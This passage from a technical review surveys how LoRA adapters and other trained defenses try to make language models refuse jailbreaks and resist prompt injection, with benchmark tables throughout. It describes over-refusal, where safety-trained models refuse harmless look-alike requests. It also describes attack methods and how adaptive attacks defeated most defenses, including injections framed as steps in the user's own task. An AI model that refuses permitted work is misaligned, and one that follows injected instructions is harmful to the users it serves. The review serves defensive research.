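| Supervised, full, mixed data | 16.25% | 2.26% | 61.4 | 6.80 |
| DPO, LoRA, safety data | 29.40% | 15.11% | 71.6 | 7.71 |
| DPO, full, safety data | 15.95% | 1.40% | 66.4 | 7.64 |
| DPO, full, mixed data | 29.95% | 10.46% | 69.2 | 7.66 |

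Supervised full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped nearly every attack but lowered the model's mathematics score by about 11 points. Adding ordinary data recovered only one of those points and raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 16.25%. The supervised LoRA adapter was safer than the model fully fine-tuned on the mixed data and much better at mathematics. About one WildJailbreak attack in 13 still succeeded against it, so it is a good compromise but not the strongest defense.

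An adapter trained with DPO protects much less, cutting the WildJailbreak ASR by only about a quarter. On Mistral 7B, 40% of the attacks still succeeded. DPO changes the weights less, which preserves the model's abilities but limits the gain in safety. The amount of training may contribute, since full fine-tuning with DPO ran for one pass through the data and supervised full fine-tuning ran for three.

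The supervised results look similar on other models, including a larger Qwen model. Each cell gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, with the MATH-500 score in brackets.

| Model | Before training | LoRA, safety data | Full, safety data | Full, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.30% (45.8) | 0.45% (45.6) | 0.05% (32.6) | 15.30% (42.0) |
| Mistral 7B | 56.70% (10.0) | 7.15% (12.6) | 0.00% (0.4) | 29.35% (14.4) |
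| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.55% (74.8) | 6.10% (71.0) | 0.10% (59.4) | 14.50% (65.4) |

Some of the damage from full fine-tuning is probably over-refusal rather than lost knowledge. Supervised full fine-tuning on safety data lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, from 54.5% to 9.3%, well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. An answer counts as correct only if it starts with the right letter, so refusals and badly formatted answers count as errors. The fine-tuned model still solved 66.3% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 68.6% before training. Mou and colleagues read answers from models trained only on safety data and found that the models often refused harmless instructions.

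Some of the SG-Bench attacks may resemble those in training, because the training prompts came from jailbreaks shared online and SG-Bench applies six well-known techniques. This might be why the adapter did better on SG-Bench than on WildJailbreak. All the tests also used fixed attacks, and Mou and colleagues list attackers who adjust their attacks to the adapter as an open problem.

Developers keep discovering new jailbreaks, so the team also tried adding protection in stages. They divided the 15 types of attack into three groups and trained on one group after another. On Qwen2.5 7B, the WildJailbreak ASR fell from 40.05% to 32.55%, 21.70% and finally 14.55%, while the MATH-500 score fell by only one point. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR fell from 18.30% to 1.50%. Training on all the attacks at once had worked better, lowering the ASR to 7.80% on Qwen and 0.45% on Llama.

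Mou and colleagues compared these successive patches with full fine-tuning by DPO, which ended at 21.35% on Qwen and 8.65% on Llama. Llama's MMLU score also fell by ten points. Because the adapters used supervised training, the comparison does not separate the effect of LoRA from that of the training method.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, using different data and a different judge. Their results show little difference in safety, although they write that LoRA consistently does worse. On requests similar to the training data, the share of safe answers was 87.6% with LoRA and 89.2% with full fine-tuning on Gemma 2 2B, 92.4% and 92.2% on Gemma 2 9B, and 92.0% and 92.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. A written safety instruction did about as well on all three models. General ability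 differed far more on Llama, where the average score on four multiple-choice tests was 0.652 with LoRA and 0.339 with full fine-tuning.

Changing the adapter's starting values made a larger difference. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many simpler features, to find features that differ between safe and unsafe answers. They then initialized the LoRA matrix *B* with the directions of these features. The share of safe answers rose to between 96.8% and 99.6% on the three models, with no more trained parameters than an ordinary adapter of the same rank.

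### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers often produce them by training an ordinary chat model further, which can undo some of its safety training. Thinking itself may also make answers less safe. Qwen3 models let the user switch thinking on or off, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) found more unsafe answers with it on at all four model sizes tested. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter one. But the three safest of the 32 models that Huawei researchers studied in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) were all reasoning models.

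Refusal training can restore a model's lost safety, but it often makes the model much less accurate at reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Safety Tax* by fully fine-tuning s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful requests with one of two kinds of refusal. DirectRefusal puts the same short thought before each refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning. The table shows the share of harmful questions that received harmful answers, and the average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science.

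| Stage | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but left it worse at reasoning than the chat model from which it came. SafeChain did less damage and gave much less protection. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) gives a formal definition. If *J* is a model's reasoning performance, θ₀ its weights before safety training and θ its weights afterwards, a tax exists when

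$$\Delta = J(\theta)-J(\theta_0)<0.$$

By this measure, the tax on s1.1-32B was 30.9 percentage points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether LoRA avoids the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability that safety training can cause. They trained two DeepSeek-R1 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the DirectRefusal dataset, using either full fine-tuning or a rank-1 adapter on the feed-forward blocks. They measured reasoning with mathematics, science and programming tests. The best LoRA versions of the 7B model matched or exceeded the original model on every reasoning test, but their safety scores were about three percentage points below those of full fine-tuning. On the 14B model, LoRA was about as safe as full fine-tuning and slightly weakened reasoning.

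The safety test consisted of 310 direct harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not add jailbreaks, so their results show that the adapter restored ordinary refusals but not whether it would withstand a user trying to get around them. They saved a version of the model after each pass through the data, ten for LoRA and five for full fine-tuning. Picking the best of ten by test score somewhat inflates LoRA's results, although the fully fine-tuned versions had also lost accuracy.

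The learning rate may account for part of the tax. Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned at 0.00005, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman used that rate for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Mou and colleagues found that high rates make a fully fine-tuned model lose abilities, while low rates leave an adapter undertrained, so they used 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for LoRA. Qwen2.5 7B still lost about 11 points in mathematics when fully fine-tuned at 0.000001, so the learning rate cannot explain all of the tax.

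Over-refusal probably contributes here as well. An earlier evaluation of programming ability started each model's answer with a sentence introducing the code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this sentence because it led fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would often have refused. It also made the other models skip their reasoning. A low score after refusal training may therefore mean that a model refuses problems it could still solve.

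### How small the adapter can be

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also varied the adapter's rank on the 14B model. Rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance of safety and reasoning. Reasoning declined slightly between ranks 1 and 8 and more at higher ranks, while safety fell between ranks 4 and 64. They suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to train. Their scaling may also have limited the larger adapters, because they kept the constant α at 16, so the factor α/*r* in the LoRA formula fell from 16 at rank 1 to 0.25 at rank 64.

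The best place for the adapter was the up-projection, the matrix that widens each vector inside a feed-forward block. Adapting it alone worked as well as adapting the whole block, and slightly better on programming tests. Adapting the down-projection, which narrows the vector, gave clearly worse results. Adding the attention blocks made little difference. Of the model's 48 layers, the middle ones mattered most. In mathematics and science, an adapter on layers 17 to 32 did about as well as one on every layer, and in programming it did only slightly worse. Adapters on 16 earlier or 16 later layers did worse.

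These results fit the idea of a refusal direction, which researchers have found most clearly in the middle layers. A rank-1 update could push the activations along this direction. Whether this also makes the safeguard easier to cancel is a separate question.

The best rank is sometimes higher than 1, however. Mou and colleagues found that very low ranks hurt general performance slightly more and that very high ranks weakened safety. Their 14B chat model did best at rank 16. They trained on varied jailbreaks, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained on direct requests with near-identical refusals, which may need less capacity.

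Adapters are one of several ways to reduce the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes others, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning and choosing better examples of reasoning about safety.

### Do safety updates avoid the model's own weights?

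Mou and colleagues explain LoRA's results geometrically. Any weight matrix *W* has a singular value decomposition, *W* = *USV*ᵀ. The columns of *V* are directions in the matrix's input, the columns of *U* are the corresponding directions in its output, and *S* holds the strength of each connection. Suppose that the original matrix *W*₀ responds only to inputs in one subspace and the safety update Δ*W* only to inputs in another, at right angles to the first. An input then splits into two parts, *x*₀ and *x*_Δ, and

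$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,x = W_0x_0+\Delta W x_\Delta.$$

The update would leave the original computation on *x*₀ unchanged. To test this, the team took the eight strongest input directions of *W*₀ and of Δ*W* and calculated the similarity of each pair. The similarity is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Even in the matrices with the most overlap, the highest similarity was usually below 0.1 for LoRA, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

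This evidence is weaker than it seems. A matrix such as the up-projection normally responds to every direction in its input, so no update can avoid all of them, and the test covers only the eight strongest of thousands. A similarity below 0.1 is also close to what chance would produce. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B typically have a similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the highest similarity among all the pairs in such a comparison would be roughly 0.06.

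The small overlap could well be due to chance, because LoRA normally initializes *A* randomly and the input directions of the update *BA* are combinations of the rows of *A*. If training moves those rows only a little, an adapter for any purpose would overlap little with the original weights. However, Mou and colleagues found more overlap, and more loss of general ability, in adapters they trained on finance and programming, so the subject of the training data seems to have some effect.

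Their measurements of activations support the explanation more directly. LoRA shifted activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless requests and more on jailbreaks, as a selective safeguard should, whatever the geometry behind it. Its advantage doesn't come from smaller updates, since it changed most weight matrices more than full fine-tuning did.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a much smaller difference in overlap. One of their measures is

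$$\frac{\lVert W_0^{\top}\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert W_0\rVert\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert},$$

which is 0 when the update and the original matrix write to output directions at right angles to each other. LoRA scored lower than full fine-tuning in most parts of the model, but sometimes only slightly. They then tried to reduce the overlap further, either by penalizing it during training or by removing the update's components along the strongest directions of *W*₀ afterwards. The most promising version removed both input and output components. It improved the balance of safety and reasoning on the mathematics and science tests, helped slightly on one programming test and hurt slightly on another. If overlap were the main cause of the safety tax, removing it should probably have helped more consistently, although LoRA had left little damage to repair.

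A stronger version of the theory is that safety has its own subspace. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no evidence of such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed each model's weights. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay along those directions. The mathematics updates were more useful, and the harmful updates more harmful, than when they kept only the part along random directions. When they removed the safety-training directions from an update trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, harm and mathematical ability fell together.

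These experiments concern the overlap between safety training and later training, whereas Mou and colleagues measured the overlap between a safety adapter and the original weights. An adapter can interfere little with a model's abilities even if safety doesn't occupy a separate part of the weights. The evidence doesn't justify treating a refusal adapter as a self-contained safety module.

### Over-refusal after adapter training

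Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless questions that resemble jailbreaks. Tests of mathematics and general knowledge can miss this important side effect because their questions look nothing like jailbreaks. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) also asked models harmless questions that used role-play or invented scenarios in the style of a jailbreak.

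The researchers gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 jailbreak prompts and sampled 64 answers to each. Three guard models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers kept the 2,388 prompts that had produced both harmful and safe answers, and trained a LoRA adapter on the half that had most often produced harmful ones, using the model's own safe answers as targets. In other runs, they added an equal number of harmless prompts that resembled the jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers, or used a random half of the jailbreaks. A control run used only ordinary harmless requests.

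| Training of Llama 3 8B with LoRA | WildJailbreak, ASR | Refusals of harmless look-alikes | Refusals of plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Plain harmless requests (control) | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |

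The adapter stopped most of the remaining attacks, but largely by refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak. A smaller Llama model refused even more of the prompts that only looked like jailbreaks: 90.0%, up from 14.3%. The control run showed only a small part of this increase, so most of it came from the training data and not from LoRA itself. Adding such prompts to the training data helped, but even with the best mixture, the 8B model still refused almost a third of them.

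This weakens the claim that LoRA training on safety data alone preserves a model's usefulness. Mou and colleagues trained their adapters on jailbreaks but not on harmless prompts that resemble them. They checked for over-refusal only by reading some of the answers, so their adapters may have the same problem, which MATH-500 and MMLU scores would not show. Security researchers and novelists would notice it first, because their harmless requests can resemble attacks.

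*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a comparison of guard models that screen prompts, also suggests that the number of trained weights matters less than whether the model must give a reason for its verdict. Models that gave only a verdict scored 55.7 on WildJailbreak with LoRA and 57.7 with full fine-tuning. When they also had to write a reason, the scores rose to 69.0 and 68.7. Over-refusal rates varied so much between training runs that neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning had a clear advantage.

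### Refusal training that made models less safe

Safety training in English often protects less well in other languages. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to close this gap by training three small models to imitate OpenAI's o1-mini, which was safer than any of them. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the models on MultiJail, a different set of 3,150 prompts, also in ten languages. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer.

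| Model | Before training | All of o1-mini's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on all the answers made every model less safe, although Llama's change could have been due to chance. Three other models with 12 to 14 billion parameters also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points. Full fine-tuning raised Gemma's rate to 19.8%, nearly as much as LoRA did, so using adapters did not cause the increase.

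o1-mini's answers seem to cause much of the problem. Another model classified only 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as borderline cases, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject. Small models may have learned from the borderline answers to engage with harmful requests without learning where o1-mini would stop. Training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally, but Gemma still became less safe, so borderline answers cannot be the only cause. Distillation may also systematically weaken safety, according to the Huawei study.

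Two of the test languages, Swahili and Javanese, did not appear in the training data. After training, Llama gave about 3% fewer unsafe answers in these languages, and many more of its Javanese answers were both safe and relevant. Qwen gave more unsafe answers after training because it had become more fluent in both languages. Its earlier answers had been safer partly because it failed to understand the questions, and 87% of its Swahili answers had been irrelevant or incoherent.

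The adapters also reduced mathematical ability. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 62.6% and Qwen's from 92.1% to 87.5%, and training on simple refusals alone did not prevent the loss. Zhang and colleagues used seven times as much data as Mou and colleagues and a learning rate 20 times as high, either of which could explain why their results differ. A low-rank adapter can therefore damage a model's other abilities too, if it is trained on enough data or at a high enough learning rate.

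## Adapters trained against attacks, and attackers who adapt

Refusal adapters usually learn from a fixed collection of requests, and most tests of them use fixed attacks. To prepare for new attacks, developers have tried two more ambitious approaches. One is to disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers, whatever prompt produced them. The other is to attack the model during training and teach it to withstand the attack. LoRA adapters can implement both defenses, and the first results were very good.

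### Circuit breakers

Refusal training teaches a model to open its answer with a refusal. If a jailbreak gets the model past that opening, little stops it from finishing the harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to interrupt the harmful answer as the model generates it. Users can ask for the same dangerous instructions in countless ways, but the team reasoned that the activations behind the instructions would be much the same each time, so a defense aimed at those activations would not have to be designed for a particular attack.

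The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful exchanges. The other contains ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, examples of refusals. Let *h*(*x*) be the original model's activations on a text *x*, and *h*′(*x*) the activations of the model with the adapter. On harmful text, the training lowers a rerouting loss:

$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h(x),h'(x))\big).$$

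The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss therefore turns the activations away from their usual direction and stops pushing once they reach a right angle. On the other texts, a retain loss keeps the activations where they were:

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\lVert h(x)-h'(x)\rVert_2.$$

At the start of training all the weight is on rerouting, and by the end the two losses count equally.

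Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and put LoRA adapters in every layer up to the 20th. They preferred LoRA to changing the weights directly because training was more stable and preserved the model's abilities better. Training took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU. Llama 3 refuses most harmful requests, so it rarely produces the activations that the training is meant to reroute. The team therefore removed the request from some of the harmful exchanges, leaving only the answer.

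A model trained this way should still refuse a plain harmful request. If a jailbreak gets it to start complying, its activations depart from their usual pattern and the answer usually turns into nonsense. In one example, the team wrote the opening of a harmful answer for the model, and the activations from layer 10 onwards changed before the model added a word.

The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench. Prefilling attacks supply the beginning of the model's answer, and embedding attacks feed the model arbitrary vectors instead of text, as an adversarial soft prompt does. R2D2 is an earlier defense that used GCG attacks during training.

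| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Mistral 7B, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% | 16.5% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% | 59.9% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% | 46.9% |
| Embedding | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% | 46.3% |
| Average of ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% | 31.7% |

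R2D2 resisted GCG, the attack it had trained on, slightly better than Mistral with circuit breakers did, but PAIR still succeeded against it 60% of the time. R2D2 also refused 10.6% of harmless requests from real users, compared with 3.4% for the Mistral model. On Llama 3, circuit breakers raised this refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%.

However, adapters trained on a single category of harm protected best against requests from that category. The team also chose the training settings using fixed HarmBench attacks and claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations. Later in 2024, Nathaniel Li and others tested longer conversations with human attackers in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*.

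About a month after the embedding results appeared, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reran the embedding attack with different settings and raised its success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral. When they also sampled 20 answers per request and counted a request as a success if any answer succeeded, both rates reached 100%. Sampling 20 answers makes the test stricter for the model as well as the attack stronger, but a hand check of 20 successes found only one false positive.

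The same attack succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, including Llama 2 7B Chat. Schwinn and Geisler call this level of access unrealistic for closed models, since an attacker who can feed in arbitrary vectors normally has the model's weights. They recommend using the attack to check surprising claims. Other testers had already jailbroken these models by hand with ordinary text.

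### Latent and continuous adversarial training

R2D2 is an example of adversarial training, in which an attacker searches for weaknesses while the defender trains. Searching for attack text is slow because text is discrete. Continuous adversarial training avoids this problem by letting the attacker use gradients to adjust the input embeddings directly. Latent adversarial training adjusts activations at later layers in the same way.

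Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe the method as two nested loops. Split the model into a first part *f*, which turns the request *x* into activations, and a second part *g*, which turns those activations into an answer. In the inner loop the attacker looks for a small change δ to the activations that makes a harmful answer *ỹ* likely:

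$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

In the outer loop the defender keeps δ in place and adjusts the trained parameters θ to make a safe answer *y* likely instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The limit ε is necessary because an attacker who could set the activations freely could force almost any answer. The team attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, each with its own limit, and changed the activations only at the request's token positions. They also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's abilities. The loops work the same way whether θ is a LoRA adapter or all the weights.

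The table shows the results on Llama 3 8B. The last column is for refusal training with added attacks on both the embeddings and the later activations.

| Test | No extra training | Refusal training | With both kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, ASR | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR, ASR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling, ASR | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG, ASR | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
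| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Relative training computation | none | 1 | 9 |

Refusal training alone made the model slightly more vulnerable to PAIR. Adding attacks to the training corrected this but slightly reduced the model's general knowledge. The Llama 3 experiment added both kinds of attack together, so it does not show how much each contributed. On Llama 2 7B, training on both kinds made the model more robust on average than training on embedding attacks alone. The combination also did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

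The attacks' true success rates may be even lower, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automated judge reported were false alarms. But the attacks were standard ones, not tailored to the defense. The team also jailbroke the trained Llama 3 model by hand, though they found this relatively difficult.

### StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign

The best-known trained defenses against prompt injection come from a group around Sizhe Chen, who also led the DefensiveToken study. StruQ, the first of them, puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate, marked slots. It then fine-tunes the model on examples with an injected instruction in the data slot to raise the probability of the answer to the real instruction.

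Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that this objective does not ensure that the attacker's answer becomes unlikely. An image classifier has few possible outputs, so making the right one more likely makes the wrong ones less likely, but a language model has so many possible answers that the right one can gain probability while the attacker's remains likely too. SecAlign therefore uses a preference loss such as DPO, with the answer to the injected instruction as the unsafe answer.

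SecAlign models were trained on only two simple kinds of injection. In the original tests, no handwritten injection succeeded. Three automated attacks (GCG, AdvPrompter and NeuralExec) mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, less than a quarter of their success rate against StruQ. Chen and colleagues concluded that the defense generalized to "unknown and yet-to-come attacks". The StruQ and SecAlign objectives can each be used to train an adapter or all of a model's weights. In the DefensiveToken experiments, StruQ was trained both ways and SecAlign was trained with LoRA.

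When the group applied SecAlign to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even if it came from the user, because the training examples always placed the injection at the end of the data. On AgentDojo, a test in which the model uses software tools to carry out office and travel tasks, the share of tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links shortcuts like this in fine-tuned defenses to false refusals and worse performance on harmless inputs.

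*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) corrected this by placing about half of the injections at the start of the data. It also used the undefended model's own answers as training targets. Training on answers from the more capable GPT-5 gave worse protection. On SEP, an injection benchmark, 36.2% of fixed attacks succeeded after training on GPT-5's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on the model's own. On AgentDojo, the defended 70B model completed 84.5% of tasks, and the success rate of the benchmark's fixed injections fell from 14.7% to 1.9%.

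Because Meta SecAlign is a LoRA adapter, developers can weaken or strengthen the defense after training by changing the scaling constant α. Lower values make the model slightly more useful but let more injections through.

In the published results, GCG attacks already succeeded 47.1% of the time against the defended 70B model and 20.7% of the time against the 8B version. These rates were lower than SecAlign's but far higher than those for fixed injections.

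### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published the strongest evidence against such defenses. They attacked them using gradient-based optimization, reinforcement learning, automated search and more than 500 human participants. For each defense they chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work, so not every defense faced all four.

The table compares fixed attacks with the adaptive attacks. The AgentDojo figures for defenses that the team added to an existing model are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a defense, fixed injections succeeded against that model 30% of the time and the search attack always succeeded. The fixed-attack figures for RPO, circuit breakers and StruQ come from earlier experiments on other models.

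| Defense | Approach | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt markers | 28% | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeated user task | 21% | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Optimized suffix | 15.7% | Reinforcement learning, gradients | 98%, 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Trained model | 3.8% | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trained model | below 1% | Reinforcement learning | every case tested |
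| Meta SecAlign | Trained model | 2% | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test question | near 0% | Reinforcement learning | every case tested |
| MELON | Second run without the user's task | 0% | Search | 89% |

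Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely improved on the undefended Gemini model even against fixed injections. The trained defenses deteriorated most under adaptive attack. Meta SecAlign's attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% on the same benchmark, and Nasr and colleagues concluded that it offered essentially no protection against an adaptive attacker. Circuit breakers failed on HarmBench, where they had looked strongest, this time against an attacker using text rather than vectors.

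In the table, a low ASR under fixed attacks was a poor predictor of ASR under adaptive attacks. The rows use different benchmarks and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. PIGuard had the lowest adaptive ASR, but adding it cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

The human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes. They did not know which defenses they faced, but they found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Together they succeeded in all 29 scenarios also used to test the search attack, sometimes after about 50 attempts. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than the search attack. The group's perfect record therefore reflects its size as well as individual skill, though a deployed model also faces many attackers.

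### Trained parameters or training objective?

These failures may occur because an adapter changes too little of the model, in which case full fine-tuning should do much better. The DefensiveToken experiments offer only limited support for this explanation. The fully fine-tuned version of StruQ resisted GCG better than the LoRA version on three of the four models, but it still failed nearly half the time on two of them.

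Models without a safety adapter also failed. The search attack succeeded in 75% of the AgentDojo cases against GPT-5 Mini, which had only OpenAI's built-in defenses, although none of the benchmark's fixed injections worked on it. Detectors and written prompts, which don't change the main model's weights, also failed. The number of trained parameters may affect how robust a defense is, but it cannot explain all these failures. The most direct test of its effect would be to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning of the same defense, which Nasr and colleagues did not do.

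They attribute this to the attacks used in training. Research on image classifiers has shown that training on fixed or weak attacks gives little protection against an attacker who adapts. Only training that optimizes the attack against the current model at each step has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used. This explanation fits Meta SecAlign and StruQ well, since both learned from simple injections. It also fits R2D2, which withstood GCG but not PAIR.

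This explanation fits circuit breakers less well. Nasr and colleagues group them with defenses trained on existing attacks, but Zou and colleagues trained theirs on harmful answers, hoping to avoid depending on particular attacks. A more likely weakness is the assumption that harmful answers always involve similar activations. The adapter reroutes activations that resemble those in its training data, so an attacker can look for different activations that produce the same answer. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes work by Bailey and others in which attackers optimized for a harmful answer and harmless-looking activations at the same time, and got past several defenses that rely on activations.

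### The same adapter with stronger training

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *SecPO* by changing the training while keeping the adapter the same. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with the rank-64 LoRA setup of Meta SecAlign, which has about 140 million trained parameters, less than 2% of the model. For each training example, an attacking model made 240 attempts to find an injection that worked against the latest version of the defended model, which then trained on the best one. This took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs.

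The team also changed the loss. DPO measures progress relative to the undefended model's behavior on the same input. With an injected input, this is a poor standard, because the undefended model tends to follow the injection. SecPO compares the new model with the undefended model's behavior on the clean input instead. With *s* for the answer to the user's task and *u* for the answer to the injection, it minimizes

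$$-\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(s\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(s\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(u\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(u\mid x_{\text{clean}})}\Big).$$

For any one example, the two losses push the weights in the same direction but with different force, σ(−*m*), where *m* is the expression in the large brackets or its DPO equivalent. Suppose an injection moves the undefended model's preference towards the attacker's answer by 100 units of log-probability, and β is 0.1. At the start, *m* is 0 for DPO and −10 for SecPO. After training has undone half of the shift, *m* is 5 for DPO and −5 for SecPO, so the force is 0.7% of its maximum for DPO and 99% for SecPO. DPO has therefore nearly stopped learning from the injection while it still influences the model, but SecPO continues to learn from it.

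The team tested the adapters against three adaptive attacks that it had not used in training. Genetic, which reproduces the search attack by Nasr and colleagues, had 800 attempts per case, as did TAP. PISmith used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each model and then had ten attempts.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Genetic, ASR | TAP, ASR | PISmith, ASR | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
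| None | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 46.9% |
| Simple injections, DPO (Meta SecAlign) | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 47.3% |
| Optimized injections, DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% | 47.1% |
| Optimized injections, SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% | 47.5% |

Stronger training attacks produced most of the improvement, and the new loss then cut the remaining attack success rates by more than half. The adapter's size and shape stayed the same, so at least for this task, a small adapter can learn far more robust behavior than it learned from Meta SecAlign's training.

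The results also qualify the argument that attacks must be optimized against the model being trained. Chen and colleagues reused the injections found for the Llama model to train a LoRA adapter for Qwen3.6 27B, without any new search. Training with DPO reduced the Genetic attack's success rate from 93.7% to only 60.9%, while SecPO reduced it to 13.3%, almost as low as on Llama. Training on fixed attacks can therefore give substantial protection if the attacks are strong enough and the loss uses them well. The attacks also need to be varied, since *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that adversarial training remains brittle when its examples cover too few strategies.

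On 80 AgentDojo cases, the Genetic attack succeeded 8.8% of the time against the trained Qwen model, compared with 78.8% against Meta SecAlign. This is a real advance, but a language model wrote both the training attacks and the test attacks. The test did not include human attackers, who had outperformed the search attack. Many of the attacks that still worked presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own. In 75 of 140 such cases on another benchmark, the model also completed the user's task, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

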